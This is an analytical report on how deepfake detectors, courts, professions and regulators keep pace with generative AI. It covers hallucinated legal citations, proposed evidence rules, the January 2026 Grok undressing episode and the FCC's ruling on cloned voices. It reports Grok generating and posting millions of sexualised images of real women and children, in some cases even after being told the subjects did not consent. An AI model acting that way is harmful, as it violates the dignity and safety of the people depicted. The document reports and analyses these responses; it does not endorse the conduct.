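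Another way to make a detector last is to look for traces that developers have no reason to remove. Most video generators save computing power by compressing several consecutive frames, often four, into one unit and later decoding them together. Frame quality then rises and falls slightly with position in the group. Viewers can't see this pattern, and cameras, which record each frame separately, don't produce it.

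Sun and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, found a way to measure the pattern without training on any fakes. They run a video through a standard compression model several times, starting one frame later each time, and check whether the errors rise and fall regularly. The pattern was significantly stronger than in real videos for 30 of the 36 generator versions they could compare. On DF26, this test alone had an AUC of 76.2%, higher than any of 15 detectors the team had retrained. Combined with the team's own trained detector, it reached 85.2%.

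The pattern is weak in videos with little movement, and videos from two generators, Gen-2 and Pika, showed less of it than real videos did. It will last only as long as generators compress video this way. Now that the method is public, forgers have a reason to remove the pattern, even if ordinary developers don't.

### Continuous retraining

A company can also expect each version of its detector to go out of date and plan to keep replacing it. BitMind, which sells deepfake detection, relies on an open competition for new designs. Some participants earn rewards for supplying new fakes and others for detecting them, and the organisers refresh the test material about every four hours. BitMind's staff then develop the winning designs into product versions labelled by date.

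Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested successive versions of a detector on a fixed set of fakes from generators that the earliest version had not trained on. The AUC rose from 84.2% to 90.2% for images and from 86.4% to 93.6% for video. Later versions could have trained on fakes from those generators, so the result shows that updates can repair a detector, but not that it can recognise fakes from generators nobody has seen yet.

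Both authors work for BitMind, but they also report an unflattering result. On videos that circulated online in 2024, their detector had an AUC of 82.2%, yet it caught only 24% of the fakes when they set the false-positive rate at 1%. A large platform might need a rate at least that low, since even 1% would mean wrongly flagging 10,000 of every million real videos.

A stricter test of continuous retraining would introduce generators in the order they were released. Miyachi and Uys describe one, AI-GenBench, which trains a detector on generators released before a cut-off date, tests it on those released afterwards, then moves the date forward and repeats. This prevents the detector from being trained on a generator before it is tested on it. A company could use the same design to find out how often it needs to update its detector.

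### Retraining time, deployment time and useful life

Whether a detector keeps up depends on three durations, which can differ widely for the same tool.

**Retraining time** is the time between the first fakes from a new generator and a detector that catches them. Computing is a small part of this, since even the full retraining in Fontana and colleagues' study took only days. Collecting examples can take longer. Researchers can make their own fakes if anyone can use the generator, but if a criminal group keeps it private, researchers have to find enough fakes in circulation. Richings and colleagues needed videos of about 100 different people for the best results.

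**Deployment time** is the time between retraining a detector and using it on real material. None of these studies measures it. A company that hosts its detector can update every customer at once, but a newsroom that has downloaded one must install the new version itself. The newsroom should also recheck the threshold, as FOX's results on Firefly show.

A detector's **useful life** varies by generator. FOX still worked well on most generators released after its selection data, but it never worked on FLUX.2 Klein. Useful life also depends on how many missed fakes the user can tolerate. A recall of 64% may be acceptable to a researcher estimating how common deepfakes are, but not to a bank checking customers' identities over video calls.

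Suppose a new generator that can defeat a platform's detector appears every eight months. The developer takes three weeks to collect examples and two days to retrain the detector, and the platform takes ten weeks to test and install the update. New fakes would get through for about 13 weeks in every 35, or 38% of the time, even though retraining succeeds every time. Halving the retraining time would save one day. Cutting testing and installation to two weeks would reduce the gap to about five weeks, or 15% of the time.

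This calculation assumes that the developer notices the new generator immediately. But a failing detector may produce few extra false alarms, so its users have no obvious reason to complain. The developer can find out sooner by regularly testing the detector on fakes from the newest generators.

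## How quickly do professions change their rules?

A platform can update its detector without its users doing anything, whereas a professional rule works only if people follow it. A profession can often issue a rule quickly, but its members then have to learn about it and change what they do, and some never will.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who should have known the rules. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. In January 2026, his opponents in *Leiske v. Kidd* told the court that his brief contained invented quotations. The next day he admitted that he had revised it with a generative AI tool without checking the citations, and he filed a correction. The corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to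 pay $2,500.

### Invented citations

Chatbots sometimes hallucinate, or make things up, including court decisions. The first widely reported punishment for this in legal work came in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of rulings in such cases.

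The fine came 204 days after ChatGPT's release and 45 days after a court in Western Australia had noticed made-up legal authorities in the appeal of a man who had no lawyer. The judge who imposed the fine could act quickly because he needed no new rule. Lawyers who sign a document in an American federal court already had a duty to check it.

Guidance for the whole profession took longer. The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, published Formal Opinion 512 on 29 July 2024, 403 days after the fine. The opinion explains how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. Vaquill, a legal data company, quotes the opinion as saying that managers "must establish clear policies" on AI use, and notes that how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. The ABA cannot discipline lawyers itself, which is the job of state courts and the bodies they oversee.

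Individual courts have responded differently. At the end of May 2023, within days of the first press reports about *Mata*, the Texas federal judge Brantley Starr told lawyers to certify that a person had checked any text drafted by AI. The federal appeals court that covers Texas later considered such a requirement for its own cases but rejected it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one state amended its court rules in 2026 so that filings must include a verification that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

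Britain was still working on its rules more than three years after *Mata*. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) describes recommendations on witness statements, expert evidence and people without lawyers. Soon afterwards, a judge told expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI, in line with the recommendations, according to *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026).

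### Did lawyers change their behaviour?

Charlotin's database has grown quickly. It includes decisions where a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. The first two counts below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the last comes from Vaquill.

| Date | Cases in the database | Cases added per day since the previous count |
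|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total is a poor test of professional rules, because 885 of the 1,492 American cases involve people representing themselves. They owe the court honesty, but no bar association trains them. Vaquill counted the American cases involving lawyers separately and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October. The ABA's opinion came out in mid-2024, and the count for 2025 was almost 15 times the count for 2024.

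Part of the increase may come from better reporting. eDiscovery Today replies that better searching should also have turned up many cases from 2023 and 2024. This is a good argument against the idea that Charlotin has simply searched harder, since old decisions stay on file. But it doesn't rule out that judges and opposing lawyers have become more suspicious. If nobody checked a brief in 2023, no decision mentions its fake citations, so later searches won't find them.

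Lawyers also use AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms for the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The daily number of cases of American lawyers submitting invented material more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, so growth in users of that size would explain only a small part of the rise. But the survey may understate the growth in AI use, because summer associates were early adopters and someone who used AI for one email in 2025 and for every brief in 2026 counts as a user in both years. The share of AI-assisted briefs with invented material may therefore have fallen even as the number of cases rose.

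Nobody knows that share, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers file. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that the 719 cases then in the database were few compared with all the lawsuits Americans bring. The evidence does show that warnings, guidance and fines have not made the problem shrink. The programmer Simon Willison hoped in 2023 that publicity about *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake, but Willison (2025), in a post also called *AI Hallucination Cases*, described that hope as naive.

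The database grew no faster in the summer of 2026 than in the spring. This might mean that the problem is levelling off, or that one researcher can process only so many decisions. But the count was still rising in Britain. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) listed 76 confirmed or suspected cases by early September, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) followed eight weeks later.

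Mild penalties may be one reason that lawyers keep making the mistake. The median penalty is $3,000 in the 158 American lawyer cases with a dollar figure, and only 116 of the 587 lawyer cases led to a professional sanction. Courts have recently become less patient. One judge wrote that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse", but imposed a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months.

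The errors are also becoming harder to catch. Anyone can search for a made-up case and find within a minute that it doesn't exist, but somebody has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument, as in *Leiske*. Specialist software doesn't remove this work. UNC Law Library cites research that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal research tools, even though those tools look up real documents before they answer.

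### Evidence from machines

Courts also have to decide how to handle AI output that a witness presents as evidence. American federal courts admit expert testimony only if the expert's methods are reliable. An expert who relies on AI has to meet that test, but the test doesn't clearly apply to a police officer who runs a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule directly bars a witness from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

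The federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed to fill the gap with Rule 707, which would hold such output to the same standard as expert testimony. The committee published a draft on 15 August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (*Texas Law Review*). It heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

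On 7 May 2026, after about three years of work on AI, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised the draft rule but declined to move it forward. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the new version would need another round of public comment and that the committee first wanted to hear from technology experts. The committee scheduled that discussion for October. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group of companies and defence lawyers, shows that the need for any rule was still an open question.

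No rule was close to approval in late 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the rulemaking. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version would take effect for more than three years, which puts the earliest date in 2029.

The committee has been even more cautious about deepfakes. It has drafted a Rule 901(c) that would require a party who calls a recording fake to produce some evidence of fakery. If it does, the other side would have to show that the recording is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. But the committee does not think the rule is needed yet, partly because few courts have faced the problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed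 had handled a claim that evidence was a deepfake.

That figure is reassuring about disputes but less so about deepfakes, because a deepfake that fools everyone never causes a dispute. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that Ontario's rules committee was already drafting rules on both AI evidence and deepfakes, with the text due in November 2026.

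### Schools and universities

Some schools reacted faster than any court. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on 3 January 2023, 34 days after its release, though students could still use it on their own phones. The schools dropped the ban that May because they had decided that students needed to learn about AI.

Training teachers took longer. Surveys by RAND, an American research organisation, found that 23% of school districts had trained teachers to use AI by autumn 2023 and 48% by autumn 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

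Universities often leave AI policy to committees. In *With AI models and use outpacing governance, committees need help*, an opinion piece in *Times Higher Education*, McIntosh gives the example of a working group that spends 14 months on a policy for assessing students. The example is an illustration, not a documented case, but such delays matter because an assignment that AI cannot do in one semester may be easy for it in the next. By the time the group finishes, its policy could cover assignments that no longer test anything.

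Meanwhile, staff make their own decisions. McIntosh cites a 2026 survey of nearly 2,000 American higher-education staff by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in universities:

- 94% use AI tools for work.
- 56% use tools that their institution has not provided.
- 46% know of no institutional policy on such use.

Among executive leaders, the people most likely to have approved a policy, 38% were unaware of one. This suggests that many universities have none, though some staff who know of no policy may work at a university that has failed to publicise its own. McIntosh does not think unapproved use is reckless, because the approved tools are often missing or worse than the alternatives.

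Rules for students are also unsettled. Hicks notes that some law schools, including Berkeley's, now bar AI from most coursework, while nearly all summer associates use it at work. Such bans are hard to enforce because AI-text detectors are unreliable and a good essay is no longer evidence that the student wrote it.

### Journals and conferences

Scientific journals were among the fastest to make rules about AI. *Nature* announced on 24 January 2023, 55 days after ChatGPT's release, that it would not accept an AI tool as an author, because a program cannot take responsibility for a paper. *Science* adopted the same rule two days later and also banned text written by AI. Editors could make these rules without consulting the whole profession, and they could check a list of authors in seconds.

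The rule against listing AI as an author has lasted, and AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, still includes it in its 2027 policies. *Science* replaced its ban on AI-generated text in November 2023 with a requirement that authors disclose it. An editor can see a chatbot's name in the author list but cannot reliably tell which paragraphs a chatbot wrote.

By 2026 AI had created a harder problem for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. A correct proof of an important result used to be good evidence that its author understood the subject. The conference's programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write a paper containing such a proof without understanding it. Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public, carry their authors' names, and need a video in which an author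 explains the work.

STOC changed its approach within a year. For the 2026 conference, its *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback from a version of Google's Gemini that could help them find mathematical mistakes before they submitted. This approach focused on errors in the proof. The 2027 rules add a test of the author and allow both authors and reviewers to use AI.

The new rules have not kept submissions down. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. There might have been more without the limit, but a cap of five restrains only the most prolific authors. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, set a looser limit of 20 papers for most people but allows newcomers only one. The newcomer limit should reduce mass submissions from unknown authors, though it would also stop a talented student with two good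 papers from submitting both.

### What makes a profession fast or slow

| Rule | Who decides | Power to punish | How visible are violations? | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No invented citations | Each judge | Fines and suspension | High, because opponents look for them | A minute for an invented case, much longer for a misdescribed one |
| Federal rules on AI evidence | A national committee, then several higher bodies | Judges can exclude the evidence | Low for a good deepfake | High, often requiring an expert |
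| Student use of AI | Each school or university | Failing grades and expulsion | Low | High, for example an oral examination |
| No AI authors | Journal editors | Rejection or retraction | High | Seconds |
| Authors must understand their proofs | The conference's committee | Rejection | Low in the paper itself | One video per paper |

The quickest decisions came from single judges, editors and school authorities, while the most centralised process, for federal evidence rules, was the slowest. A central body does not make a profession change its rules quickly, and is more useful for spreading a rule after someone has written it. Universities have no equivalent of the ABA, so each has to write its own policy and then make its staff aware of it.

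Enforcement is fast when violations are visible and can be punished, as *Mata* showed. That hasn't been enough to change behaviour, because checking citations takes hours, the lawyers who have to do it are busy and on deadline, and the fine is uncertain and usually small. The ban on AI authors is unusual in that obeying it takes no extra work, since listing ChatGPT as an author never helped anyone write a paper.

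### Is slow deliberation worth it?

McIntosh argues that committees should not simply hurry, because deliberation makes their decisions legitimate. A witness told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules in January 2026 that the extra time needed to get Rule 707 right was "well worth it". Early school bans support this view, since New York's lasted less than five months.

The history of Rule 707 supports it too. The first draft covered all "machine-generated evidence", which most commenters thought too broad. The revised draft covers only AI, requires advance notice to the other side, and in exceptional cases lets a court accept strong validation tests in place of an expert. The committee had thought that the hearsay rule probably did not apply, because nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin has since proposed extending the ban on hearsay to statements by AI instead, which would have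 come too late if the committee had adopted the first draft.

Some critics think no rule is necessary. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the ABA called Rule 707 redundant because the rules on experts already cover complex computer analysis. According to Above the Law, lawyers who bring class actions and lawyers who work for companies, who rarely agree, both objected at the hearing. If the critics are right, the delay has kept the courts from adopting a rule they don't need.

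But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that courts already admit AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. A better rule in 2029 would not help a defendant convicted in 2026 on the output of an unreliable program. The case for waiting is therefore weaker when the people harmed by delay have no say in it, and also when a rule is easy to undo. *Science* could correct its ban on AI text within ten months, so acting early carried little risk, while a mistake in the federal evidence rules would take years to fix.

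As a compromise on deepfakes, the committee plans to finish the text of Rule 901(c) now and adopt it only if the problem grows. Furman says the rule would then be "ready to go without delay". That would save drafting time, but the public has not yet commented on the text, and it would still have to go to the Supreme Court and Congress. An unrelated amendment that won the rules committees' final approval in June 2025 reached the Supreme Court that October and could not go to Congress until the following spring.

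## When do institutions respond within days or weeks?

Regulators that already have the powers they need can act much faster than a committee still writing a rule. In January 2026, governments on several continents responded within days when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, put large numbers of sexualised images on the social network X. Two years earlier, an American regulator took 18 days to apply an old telephone law to cloned voices. These are the best counterexamples to the view that institutions are always too slow for AI.

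### Grok, day by day

xAI owns X, where Grok has a public account. In late December 2025, X users began asking that account to alter photographs of real people. Many wanted it to remove the clothes of women and children, and Grok published the results for anyone to see. Most of the dates below come from Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*.

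| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December | X launches the image-editing feature |
| 31 December | Musk shares a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 2 January | India's IT ministry sends X a notice demanding a report on what it is doing to comply with the law; Paris prosecutors confirm an investigation |
| 3 January | Reuters reports a "flood of nearly nude images of real people" |
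| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, demands an explanation |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok; X limits image creation on the network to paying users |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok, the first country to do so |
| 11 January | Malaysia restricts access |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X announces that Grok will no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing |

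(Hendrix and Jahangir date India's notice to 3 January, and Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* dates the limit on free users to 9 January.)

X announced its main restriction 11 days after the Reuters report and 16 days after the launch. No government had to pass a law first. India relied on an act from 2000 and rules from 2021, Ofcom on the Online Safety Act of 2023, and Malaysia on a communications law from 1998. The Malaysian law forbids sending obscene or indecent content, however it was made.

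The order of events suggests that governments influenced X. On 8 January, X limited the feature to paying users, but Futurism noted that they could still use it to undress strangers in images. X introduced the broader restriction only after two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its case. But American senators had also asked Apple and Google to enforce their app-store rules, and the press was covering the story daily, so it is hard to tell how much any one regulator contributed.

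### How many images Grok made first

Eleven days is quick for a regulator, but Grok was posting almost half a million images a day. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), used an analytics company's data to count more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days.

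The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to identify images of women and the other to identify sexual images. They checked a selection by hand and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period, 29 December to 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, with help from AI. It then scaled up to the estimated total of 4.6 million images:

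12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

The same method gives an estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children, based on 101 in the sample. Because that number is so small, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

CCDH's total is higher largely because it included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. The group did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or determine consent, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out. Some of the images may show adults who asked for them, and neither total is a count of victims or crimes. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) calls the 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, but an image could meet CCDH's definition without meeting a legal one.

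Even the lower estimate averages 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. At that rate, Grok would have posted more than a million in the six days between India's notice and X's first limit. The restrictions also did little for people whose images were already online. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public.

### What happened after January

X's restriction ended the mass public display of these images, but people could still make them in other ways. Conger and colleagues found that the restriction did not cover Grok's own app and website. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested the chatbot after X announced the restriction. Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when the reporters warned that the subjects did not consent, although its public account no longer produced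 such images in the same volume. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok was still hosting explicit material.

The British Parliament had made it a crime to create intimate deepfakes of adults without consent before the scandal began. Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Act including new intimate image-related offences* dates the law to 19 June 2025, but the offence could not take effect until a minister signed an order. On 5 January 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked why this was taking so long. The government answered that the procedure allows time to manage the impact of new criminal laws, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026).

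In *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*, Davies-Jones (2026) told a parliamentary committee on 15 January that the offence of making such images would begin on 6 February, 232 days after the Act that introduced it became law. The offence also covers asking someone else to make such an image. The scandal over these images probably brought the start date forward, but the offence did not apply to images people made in January.

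Ofcom took seven days to open an investigation after contacting X, and the investigation was still open nine months later. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that such cases typically take months because the company must have a full opportunity to respond if the decision is to survive a challenge. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, gave MPs another reason, which was that Ofcom did not know what Grok had actually done "until we got into the investigation" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026).

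Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding by 14 October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a separate fault that let some accounts see pornography without an age check. Ofcom can still fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer AI systems in the EU that can generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives abuse detection as an example of a safeguard. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban began 333 days after the Reuters report, which is fast for EU legislation. Legislators managed this by adding the ban to the Digital Omnibus, which they were already negotiating.

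The EU's ban on AI nudification had little immediate effect on the best-known tools. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) cites research for Green members of the European Parliament that found nine of the ten leading nudification sites still accessible on the day the ban began. The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the sites' operators had more than four months' notice after the EU published the text. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent such tools from spreading.

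The ban may also miss much of what Grok made in January. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ban covers realistic depictions of a person's intimate parts or of the person in sexually explicit activity, which may not include a picture of a stranger in a bikini.

### An old telephone law

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Act bans most automated calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed to them. The ruling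 took effect immediately and did not need a vote in Congress. The FCC had also begun preparing the previous November, when it opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls.

The New Hampshire call was a recording, so the word "prerecorded" in the law arguably covered it before the ruling. The ruling matters more for programs that generate speech during a call, because their users might otherwise have argued that the voice was neither recorded nor artificial. That September, the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million under a different law for faking the caller's number. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of state criminal charges in June 2025.

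The ruling is also less secure than a statute. The same month, the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 Act, so a judge could still decide that a particular AI voice falls outside the Act.

The next table lists each institution's first step separately from what followed. The day counts start from the robocalls for the FCC and from the Reuters report for the others.

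| Institution | First step | Days | What followed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC | Rules that AI voices are "artificial" | 18 | Fines the consultant | 249 |
| British government | Signs the order that starts the offence | 12 | Offence in force | 34 |
| Ofcom | Demands an explanation from X | 2 | Still no provisional finding on 14 October | 284 |
| EU | Orders X to keep documents | 5 | Nudification ban applies | 333 |

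Liu counts opening a formal regulatory review as a substantive response, and by that test Ofcom responded to Grok in nine days. Nine days is a fair measure of how soon the regulator took the problem seriously, but a woman whose picture Grok altered in January still had no ruling in October on whether X had broken the law.

### What made speed possible

The fast responses to Grok had four things in common: regulators already had legal powers, one company was clearly involved, hardly anyone defended the images, and somebody could switch the service off. An open-weight image generator meets these conditions less well.

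| Condition | Grok on X | Open-weight image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Powers already in law | Yes, over platforms and indecent content | Yes over people who share illegal images, but often not over whoever released the model |
| One identifiable company | xAI owned both the chatbot and the network | The original developer is usually known, but people who modify and run copies may be anonymous |
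| Undisputed harm | Yes | Yes for the abuse, but the model also has many lawful uses |
| A service that can be switched off | X could restrict it and countries could block it | Nobody can withdraw the downloaded copies |

Even with Grok, people agreed more about the harm than about who was responsible. Hendrix and Jahangir report that Ireland's communications minister blamed users instead of X, disagreeing with colleagues in government.

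Nudification websites are harder to regulate than a hosted chatbot but easier to regulate than a model on someone's own computer. A regulator can take action against a site, and in serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies, advertisers or internet providers to cut it off. But if the site runs an open-weight model, its owner or a competitor can put the same model on a new site. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* says such tools are also easy to find on Telegram and Discord, and that general-purpose AI has made them relatively simple to build.

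The FCC's ruling shows that regulators can sometimes act quickly without controlling the model. The ruling concerns the telephone call, so it would have applied equally if Kramer's recording had come from an open-weight program instead of ElevenLabs, a closed service. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. Regulators can use the same approach wherever someone misusing AI has to go through a business they supervise, such as a telephone company, a bank or an app store. It does not work when no such business is involved, as when a pupil makes a fake nude of a classmate at home and shows it to others on a phone.

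### Is the pacing problem overstated?

Some legal scholars think people worry too much about law falling behind technology, since general law applies to new inventions from the first day. The American judge Frank Easterbrook made a well-known version of this argument in a 1996 talk, *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*. He said that courts decide many cases about people who sell horses or get kicked by them, but the general rules on contracts and injuries are enough without a special law of horses. He thought the same was largely true of the internet. American regulators took a similar position in April 2023, when the head of the FTC said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

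Several cases support this view. The judge in *Mata* punished lawyers for fake citations under a duty that existed long before ChatGPT, and two of the three convictions in the first TAKE IT DOWN case rested on older criminal laws. Writing about Grok, Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement. The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its service, but none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If the Commission had challenged those reports in 2025, X might have added safeguards before the flood of sexualized images. In that case, the problem was weak enforcement, which a new law would not have fixed.

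But general law left real gaps in these cases. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses offered a useful way to sort them in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007). She broke the complaint that law cannot keep up into four separate problems: some new conduct may need a rule of its own, it may be unclear how an old rule applies, an old rule may cover too much or too little, and a rule may become obsolete. The Grok episode mostly produced rules that covered too little:

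- **Making an image.** British law punished people who shared intimate deepfakes of adults, but not those who only created them, until 6 February. It was also unclear who "shared" an image that Grok posted at a user's request.
- **Private chatbots.** Ofcom could investigate X, but the Online Safety Act did not let it investigate how the separate Grok service created illegal images, even though the service went on producing sexual content after X's restriction.
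- **Platforms.** Senator Ted Cruz called the images "a clear violation" of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but platforms' duty to remove such images did not begin until May. The Act's definition also depends on nudity or sexual conduct, so many bikini pictures would fall outside it.

The older laws that critics usually mention don't fill these gaps well. Fraud requires someone to deceive a victim for gain, and most people who used Grok to undress strangers in photographs wanted nothing from them. Harassment laws, including Britain's, often require repeated conduct by the same person, but fifty strangers might each make one request about the same woman's photograph. Negligence law is more promising, because a company can be liable for omitting reasonable precautions. Vergnolle cites a complaint alleging that xAI lacked "industry-standard guardrails". A victim can bring such a claim at once, but a court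 may need years to decide what precautions the law required.

Legislators can avoid some gaps by writing broadly, as Malaysia did in 1998, but a broad law can restrict speech that deserves protection. In 1997, the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sending "indecent" material to minors online, partly because it was too vague and covered too much speech between adults. The narrower American laws that followed have a better chance in court, but legislators have to notice each new kind of abuse before they can write a law that covers it.

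## How many capability generations pass before a response, and does it matter?

American regulators took 18 days to rule on cloned voices, while Europe's standard on quality management took 1,241 days to get from the Commission's request to legal effect. To compare such cases with the pace of AI, one can divide the response time by the time AI takes to advance one step:

ratio = response time ÷ capability interval

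A ratio of 3 means that AI advanced three steps while an institution prepared its response.

The table uses two capability intervals. The first is the doubling time of the software time horizon, which METR (2026) measured at about 130 days since 2023. The second, for images, voices and video, is the time between releases in the same medium that let people do something new, which ranged from five months to two years.

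| Response | Counted from | Days | Software doublings | Media generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on cloned voices | New Hampshire robocalls | 18 | 0.1 | 0.02–0.1 |
| *Nature*'s ban on AI authors | ChatGPT's release | 55 | 0.4 | – |
| China's generative AI rules | ChatGPT's release | 258 | 2.0 | – |
| EU ban on nudification tools | Reuters report on Grok | 333 | 2.6 | 0.5–2.2 |
| American Bar Association's guidance | ChatGPT's release | 607 | 4.7 | – |
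| TAKE IT DOWN Act, platforms' removal duty | Introduction of the bill | 700 | 5.4 | 1.0–4.6 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | ChatGPT's release | 976 | 7.5 | – |
| EN 18286 on quality management | Commission's request | 1,241 | 9.5 | – |

A dash in the last column means the rule mainly concerns text or AI in general. The table omits detection tools because no study has measured how long their users take to install an updated version.

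Six of the eight responses took longer than one doubling on the software measure. The media ratios are lower, and they are so imprecise that the ratio for the nudification ban could be above or below 1.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act, worked through

Senators introduced the TAKE IT DOWN bill on 18 June 2024, and platforms had to start removing sexual deepfakes on 19 May 2026, 700 days later.

700 ÷ 130 ≈ 5.4 doublings

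Task length would grow about 42-fold over 5.4 doublings, so if models could complete 10-minute tasks at the start, their successors could complete 7-hour tasks at the end. Given the uncertainty in METR's doubling time, the number of doublings could be anywhere from 4.3 to 6.5. The newer doubling-time estimate from Kinniment and colleagues, about 110 days, gives 6.4.

The arithmetic is correct, but we learn almost nothing about the harm from it. METR tests mainly software work, and making a fake nude doesn't require a model that can program for seven hours.

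The doublings in task length also aren't equal steps in capability, even for software. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. Almost four doublings fit in that range, so a model that started at 2 minutes would have made most of its 5.4 doublings with little gain in capability.

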